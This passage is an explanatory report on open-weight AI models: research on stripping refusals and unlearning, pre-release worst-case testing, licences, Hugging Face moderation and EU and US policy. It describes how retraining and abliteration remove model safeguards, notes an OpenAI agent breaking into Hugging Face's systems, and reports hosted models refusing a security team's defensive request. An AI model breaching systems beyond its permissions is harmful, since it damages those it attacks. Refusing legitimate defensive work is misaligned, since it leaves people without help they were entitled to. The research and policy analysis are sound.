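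Proud and Fram give a small example of how protection against one attack can fail to carry over to another. They trained three models to refuse harmless questions about film directors and to withstand one method of removing refusals. Under that attack, the models still refused at least 89 per cent of the time. Under a different attack, all three refused 20 per cent of the time or less by the first measurement, after eight steps.

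Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough retraining "safeguards for any model can be undone", and that the most a developer can do is make the work onerous. If the work is onerous enough, it might stop a hobbyist or a petty criminal, but it would not stop a government.

### Cutting a capability out

Developers sometimes discover a dangerous ability only when they test a finished model. They then want to remove just that ability, a process researchers call *unlearning*. Ordinary unlearning methods make a model less likely to give certain answers, but they do not prevent it from quickly relearning them.

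*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) proposes a way to make relearning harder. Li, Wang and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and note which internal units become more active. They then push those units in the original model into a range where further training on the subject hardly changes them, while also training the model to suppress forbidden answers and keep its other abilities.

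One test used facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. The table gives a score for how much of the forbidden material each model could reproduce after five rounds of retraining. In one version, the attacker and defender used different facts about the same authors, and in the other they used the same facts.

| Model | No defence | Defended, different facts | Defended, same facts |
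|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The defence helped much more when the defender already had the attacker's material, which would rarely happen in practice. When the defender had different facts, the defence gave the largest model no protection. It did better at removing knowledge that a model already had. After 125 steps of an attack on a 7-billion-weight model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 34 per cent with the defence and 65 per cent without it. However, that attack ran for only 150 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models faced up to 10,000.

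Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested a wider range of removal methods and reported in November 2026 that none was good enough. They wanted a method that removed a chosen capability, withstood attempts to restore it and left neighbouring skills intact. They tried to remove harmless capabilities, such as knowledge of geography and films and the ability to program in Perl, from models with up to 8 billion weights.

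Some knowledge was still there but harder to reach. Two models trained to hide geographical facts refused all 159 direct questions. When the researchers offered possible answers and asked yes or no, the models picked the right answer in 91 per cent of the cases where it was listed, compared with 96 per cent for an unmodified model. The test may have been too easy, though, because the much smaller model that suggested the answers was right about as often when it made the choice itself.

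The programming tests were stronger evidence against unlearning. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of a model to remove its Perl, the share of problems it solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps. A developer would struggle to stop at the right moment, and such edits often damaged other programming skills before they reached the target. Editing a single layer was gentler and stopped cleanly in all five attempts, but in each attempt, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost.

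Saving the model in a less precise format could also round away gentle edits, as may have happened to Perplexity's changes to DeepSeek R1. In some runs, the effect in the saved model was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller than the effect the researchers had measured during training. Rounding also erased most of the gain from the weakest attempts to restore the skill, but it offers no real defence because stronger attempts survived it.

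Methods that first try to find where a model stores a capability did no better. Proud and Fram suspect that ordinary training spreads related ideas across the same weights, which would make it impossible to remove one cleanly afterward. They conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their experiments support this for small models and harmless skills, but larger models could behave differently.

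### Testing the worst version first

A developer can also assume that someone will modify its model and test what that person could produce. OpenAI did this before it released its two downloadable models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then modified the models themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods, and kept the modified versions private.

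The researchers first trained the larger model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general abilities held up. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and practice in tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

One biology test shows why OpenAI also tested a retrained version of the model. The test requires long written answers about how to create a biological threat, and experts score about 20 per cent. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

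Retraining made little difference to the model's performance on hacking tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising ideas. Neither version completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in the company's safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model did worse on most of OpenAI's own tests than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the "High" level, but was generally a little better at biology than rival open-weight models. OpenAI's internal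 safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field, and the company went ahead with the release.

Wallace and colleagues compared OpenAI's retrained model with rival models they had not retrained, which probably made OpenAI's model look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other limits could have made it look safer. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and nobody tried restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also ran most of the tests on a product it wanted to release, although the non-profit SecureBio took part in some of them. The result describes what an attacker could do in 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

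Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with judging a model against what is already available. Each new release can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet a series of them can add up to a large increase in danger. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

Few companies do even this much. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Testing gives a developer a reason to hold a model back while that is still possible, though it doesn't make the model harder to modify.

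### What resistance would cost other users

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a set of guidelines that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote with Z.ai, the company that made GLM-5.3. It draws on two international expert reports, the International AI Safety Report 2026 and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. According to the framework, both call for urgent work on the risks of open-weight models without giving up the benefits. It also cites the International AI Safety Report for the judgement that those benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing the weights.

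Many of the benefits of releasing a model depend on people being able to change it. Tse and colleagues mention adapting models to languages with few speakers and to specialised professions that large developers might neglect. Security teams can adapt a model to look for flaws in their own systems, and some safety research needs direct access to the weights. A model that resisted all retraining would be useless for much of this.

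The methods described here are meant to block only some modifications. Li and colleagues retrained three of their protected models on economics, and the models performed almost exactly as well as unprotected ones. A filtered model should likewise be as easy as any other to adapt to subjects outside the filter. The objection that protection hinders legitimate work is stronger when that work needs the forbidden subject. Some of the virology that could help someone make a weapon could also help someone make a vaccine, and a developer that removes it decides for both of them that the model should lack it.

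Filtering also makes that decision hard to see. A user who gets a refusal knows that the developer has set a limit and can argue about it, as hobbyists and novelists do. Before any training to refuse, Rathi and Radford's filtered models instead gave medical answers that were about a tenth as likely to be correct. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had disclosed about their own filters and found no precise account of what any of them had removed. Developers who set a model's limits this way should at least publish a description of what is missing.

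With that condition, filtering out a few dangerous subjects seems better than trying to make every refusal permanent. Filtering is so far the hardest protection to undo, and people can still change most of what they complain about. A novelist could remove the refusals that spoil a horror story without also recovering instructions for a biological weapon. This is close to the middle way Arditi hoped for, at least for dangers that depend on specialist knowledge.

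## Licences, hosting platforms and law

Retraining may remove a model's safeguards, but its developer can still set written terms for its use. Ford tried this with warranties and dealer contracts, which did not bind the firms that made tractor kits. AI developers face a harder version of this problem because a derivative can reach people who have never dealt with the developer.

### Three licences compared

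The Apache License 2.0, originally written for ordinary software, imposes few conditions. OpenAI chose it for its two downloadable models, and Mistral for Mistral 7B. Users may retrain a model released under it, remove its refusals and sell the result. If they distribute a derivative, they must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but they can license their own additions under other terms.

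Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 also lets people modify the model and sell the result, but with more conditions. A company whose products already had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which affects only a few of Meta's rivals. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". All users must also follow an acceptable use policy, which bans writing malware and removing the model's safety measures, among other things.

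Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 under CreativeML Open RAIL-M, a responsible-use licence. It allows modification and sale but forbids certain uses, including harassment, exploiting children and giving medical advice. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own terms, so that they bind every later user. The licence also counts a model trained to imitate Stable Diffusion's outputs as a derivative. Its drafters reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A provider can restrict use and update the model remotely only if it hosts the model, not when users run downloaded copies on their own computers.

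| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.3 licence | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a modifier may do | Anything the law allows | Most things, except uses Meta forbids and removing safety measures | Most things, except the listed uses |
| What passes to derivatives | The licence text and notices | The agreement, the use policy and the name "Llama" | The list of forbidden uses |
| Who can enforce it | The copyright holder, mainly over missing notices | Meta | The original licensor, and later distributors under their own terms |

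Only Meta's terms deal directly with the removal of refusals, but people have still published uncensored versions of Llama 3.3. Making an uncensored copy of OpenAI's models breaks no condition of Apache 2.0.

### Terms that nobody has tested

It is unclear what Meta could do about those versions. The law has not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analysts RedMonk. The doubt arises because copyright protects what people create, and a training algorithm sets the weights. If copyright does cover them, the owner can act against anyone who copies the model without following the licence. If it doesn't, the licence is at most a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it. Someone who downloads a merge of a fine-tune may never have accepted the original licence, especially if an earlier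 uploader replaced it with a looser one, as often happens.

Developers have rarely tested the question. In March 2023, after the weights of the first Llama leaked, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded them. Meta has been less strict about its rule that the names of models trained from Llama must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek named one of the models it trained from Llama 3.3 "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B", and Meta does not appear to have objected.

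A copyright notice is a cheap way to enforce a licence if the uploader doesn't dispute it. On Hugging Face, if the uploader does, the claimant has 14 American business days to take legal action, under the terms archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A developer that went to court would have to argue that copyright covers weights. Losing that argument would weaken every licence that relies on copyright in weights, so a developer may prefer to leave the question open.

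Licence terms are also unsettled. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on stricter terms than Kimi K2. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0, but put the version with 2.4 trillion weights under a licence that restricts commercial use. The Linux Foundation has drafted a licence specifically for models, OpenMDW, which already covers 19 Nvidia models. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it as an open-source licence. The discussion had more than 90 messages when RedMonk described it, and objections to some of the definitions could still cause the application to fail.

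### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face can remove a model file or suspend an account for breaking its April 2025 content policy, without having to win an argument about copyright. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that anyone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Those who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute settlement body.

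Hugging Face's policy prohibits "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code. Almost any capable coding model could write malicious code, so Hugging Face has to decide which models are intended for that purpose.

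In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker reports that its maker, who uses the name Audnai, had marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". ("Abliteration" is a way of removing refusals by altering the weights.) Hugging Face left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 copy by Audnai, which people can download after accepting some conditions. It also left up other makers' models, including a DeepSeek derivative with "Cybersecurity-Unleashed" in its name and a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

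The name may explain why Audnai lost one model and kept the other. Only one was advertised for writing attacks, though both might be equally good at it. GitHub is more open about judging projects this way. Its rules on AI tools for making sexual images without consent, among other things, allow it to consider how a project is configured and marketed.

On that reading, Hugging Face enforces its policy against the meaning a maker gives a model, which is an unusually direct way to intervene in a dispute between relevant social groups. This is reasonable where attackers and defenders need the same software, and it stops people from openly advertising to criminals. But a maker can avoid enforcement by choosing a blander title, and those who do may be the more serious criminals. The explanation also doesn't fit every case. The makers of the model "built for offensive cybersecurity" advertised it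 just as openly, and it was still on the platform in November. Hugging Face may simply have received a complaint about one model and never looked at the rest.

Nvidia will soon be responsible for these decisions. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), the parties expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, so Nvidia doesn't yet control the site. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

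Those promises address the fear that Nvidia will favour its own products. It is already the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500, and will also set the rules for its competitors' models. Huang said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but did not commit the company to removing anything from the site. Nvidia makes money when people run models, whether or not those models refuse requests, so it has little commercial reason to take down popular ones. However, because of its size, it has more to lose from regulators and lawsuits than Hugging Face did on its own.

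### When one marketplace bans what another allows

Civitai, a marketplace for image models, used to allow adapters that reproduce a real person's appearance, as long as people didn't post sexual images of that person on the site. In May 2025, it banned these adapters altogether under pressure from payment companies. Civitai needed those companies to process its customers' payments, which gave them influence over what it hosted even though they had neither built nor used the models.

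Users then moved many of the adapters to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how its reporter traced them through an archive of Civitai's models, where each model's page had sample pictures and links to the new copies. Hugging Face has called consent a core value since *Announcing our new Community Policy*, and its policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent". But an adapter that reproduces a face produces sexual content only when somebody asks for it. A moderator could therefore read the policy as allowing most of the re-uploaded adapters, even if the people they depict never agreed to them.

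Civitai's ban made these adapters harder to find by accident, and Civitai lost the convenience of hosting them. Nobody has measured whether the ban led to fewer fake images. The people who cared enough to build an archive were probably also the most likely to keep using it.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* documents dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, with that purpose stated in their file names. When the journalists reported models that broke the consent rule, Hugging Face removed some and left others.

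General image editors can do similar damage without an adapter for a particular person. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the leading image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) writes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven would undress a woman in a photograph when given a plain instruction. According to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), the testers did not have to get round any safeguards. Hugging Face could have required the tools to refuse such requests as a condition of hosting them, since it controls what appears on its own site, though not the copies people download.

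### The rules that creators follow

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make derivative image models. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist. The researchers showed them guidelines based on Civitai's and asked what they thought of the rules, which prohibited models that depict minors, real individuals or illegal explicit content.

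Twelve of the 19 participants wanted platforms to act firmly against models that could cause serious harm. The other seven objected to strict rules, though they too wanted to prevent explicit harm. They felt they couldn't promise that a model was safe when someone else had trained the base model and they couldn't see how people used the result. One participant had found pornographic pictures that people had made with his model against his wishes. Another, who made football memes, thought that a ban on models of real people would punish harmless jokes.

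Many of the creators also wanted rules that would protect them. Nine worried that competitors would copy their models and draw away their audience, and some hoped to own their models legally and earn a living from them. One had noticed that Stable Diffusion XL produced pictures of kimonos or something unrelated when prompted for hanbok, traditional Korean dress. He collected and labelled hanbok pictures himself and used them to fine-tune a model that depicted it correctly. He had clearly added something, but what he owned is less clear, because the base model came from a company and he often felt he had no choice but to use pictures without a confirmed licence. Another participant said of Civitai that "there are no authentic models", because everything there derived from something else.

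Marketplaces generally apply a base model's licence to its derivatives, whose creators have had no practical way to enforce additional conditions of their own. Kang and colleagues report no strong American case in which the creator of an open model has pursued someone for misusing it. Existing lawsuits have come mainly from people whose work was used in the training data.

The rules that creators took most seriously came from small communities of other creators, usually on Discord. Seventeen creators relied on a community for things like feedback, technical help and new ideas. Some communities could flag or expel a member who copied another's model without credit, and one participant said nobody serious would risk it. But at least one community did not strictly enforce the marketplaces' bans on explicit material unless the harm affected a member.

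As a result, the communities protect creators well from one another but do a poor job of protecting outsiders. A woman whose face appears in someone's adapter is unlikely to be on the Discord server where members discuss it. Six participants shared some models only in private channels with people they trusted, where a marketplace's moderators can't see the models. One participant said creators are very sensitive to new policies and take them personally. Kang and colleagues infer that creators may leave a marketplace that changes its rules abruptly, and what happened to the Civitai adapters suggests this is realistic.

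The nineteen interviewees volunteered to discuss responsible development, so they may be more conscientious than most creators. Kang and colleagues also noticed that early interviewees tended to give answers that made themselves look good, so the researchers changed their questions to reduce this.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act applies whether or not anyone has accepted a licence. It places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

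A person who fine-tunes somebody else's model might become a provider too. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission also set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, it would have to document the data it had added, but not the original developer's.

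A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens, enough for a large collection of example conversations, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The modifier would have to train on 500,000 times as much text, about 5 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold.

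Far more ambitious projects also fall well short of the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens trying to teach their models the biology that had been filtered out of the training data. Training this larger model on the same amount of text would use less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Merging models requires almost no computing.

Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the original developer used. In that case, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. At the lower threshold, someone fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model would become a provider after about 80 billion tokens, still 8,000 times as many as in the example.

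The threshold spares hobbyists, universities and small companies from rules designed for large developers, and lets them know in advance whether those rules apply. It makes some sense as a measure of new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to add, but it is a poor measure of lost safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Nearly every uncensored model presumably falls far below the threshold, even though its makers have changed the behaviour that a regulator might worry about.

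The Commission could still argue that removing a powerful model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the guidelines do not bind courts. But a maker who relied on the figure would have an obvious defence, and many makers are anonymous or live outside Europe. For most derivatives, the original developer remains the only provider the Commission can realistically deal with, even though the developer can no longer change the copies.

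The Act also gives developers a reason to choose permissive licences, even though these give them less legal control over people who modify their models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence sets limits based on the number of users, as Meta's does.

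The Act also applies to people who change an AI system's purpose, even if they don't alter its weights. Someone who puts a general AI system to a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but it need not hand over documentation if it had clearly stated that people must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer's account of what its product is for therefore has legal consequences, unlike Ford's advice to farmers. The Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

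European lawmakers have also turned to restricting particular uses of AI. In October 2026 an EU ban on "nudifier" tools was on its way, according to Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026). Researchers had linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to such tools as targets or by association. Such a ban does not depend on how much computing went into a model. It is also easier to justify than a general limit on modification, because hardly anyone would defend undressing strangers in photos as a legitimate use of an image editor.

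### The American dispute over open weights

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models and raised the possibility of sanctions. American officials and companies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated.

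Industry objected within days, starting with a trade association for small start-ups. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed. Anthropic was not among the first signatories and did not join when Google and OpenAI did.

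The signatories argued that open weights give more people access to AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it. In his later announcement about Hugging Face, Huang added that universities, start-ups and public bodies can build on a capable model without training one from scratch. Many American companies already depended on Chinese models. According to one report cited by RedMonk, Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to shop around, so the figure won't hold for businesses in general.

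Opponents of a ban also had a recent example of why defenders might need an open model. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's security team asked leading hosted models for help, but they refused. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that the team turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese predecessor of GLM-5.3. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted the irony that Washington was considering a ban at the time. The incident is good evidence that blunt refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The case it makes for giving everyone the weights is weaker, since a hosted provider could offer vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

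Anthropic's main argument for caution is that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and its September study of GLM-5.3 strengthened that argument. The same month, Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation made a broader case based on all the control developers give up over downloaded copies. They would let anyone download models of limited ability for learning, attach conditions to more capable models as the risk rises, and keep the most powerful off public websites. Independent bodies, not developers, would decide which rules applied to each model.

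Toh and Jain's proposal is better suited to preventing misuse than a ban on Chinese models would be. People can strip the refusals from an American model just as easily, and a rule for American companies would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese one. A ban might still reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers or punish distillation, if the accusations are true. But Toh and Jain's proposal would need the cooperation of China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from, and a single country that allowed publication could supply everyone else.

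The evidence has also changed since 2024, when a US government agency concluded that it did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency advised the government to build up its ability to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. GLM-5.3 is the sort of development this monitoring was meant to detect, though it has so far been hard to link the model to the harm that followed its release.

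Anyone banning models based on where they come from would also have to decide how to treat derivatives. The smaller version of R1 1776, for example, is an American model, made by Meta, that DeepSeek retrained in China and Perplexity retrained again in the United States. Under the EU's one-third test, neither DeepSeek nor Perplexity is likely to have done enough training to become a provider, which would leave Meta responsible for a model with refusals that DeepSeek added.
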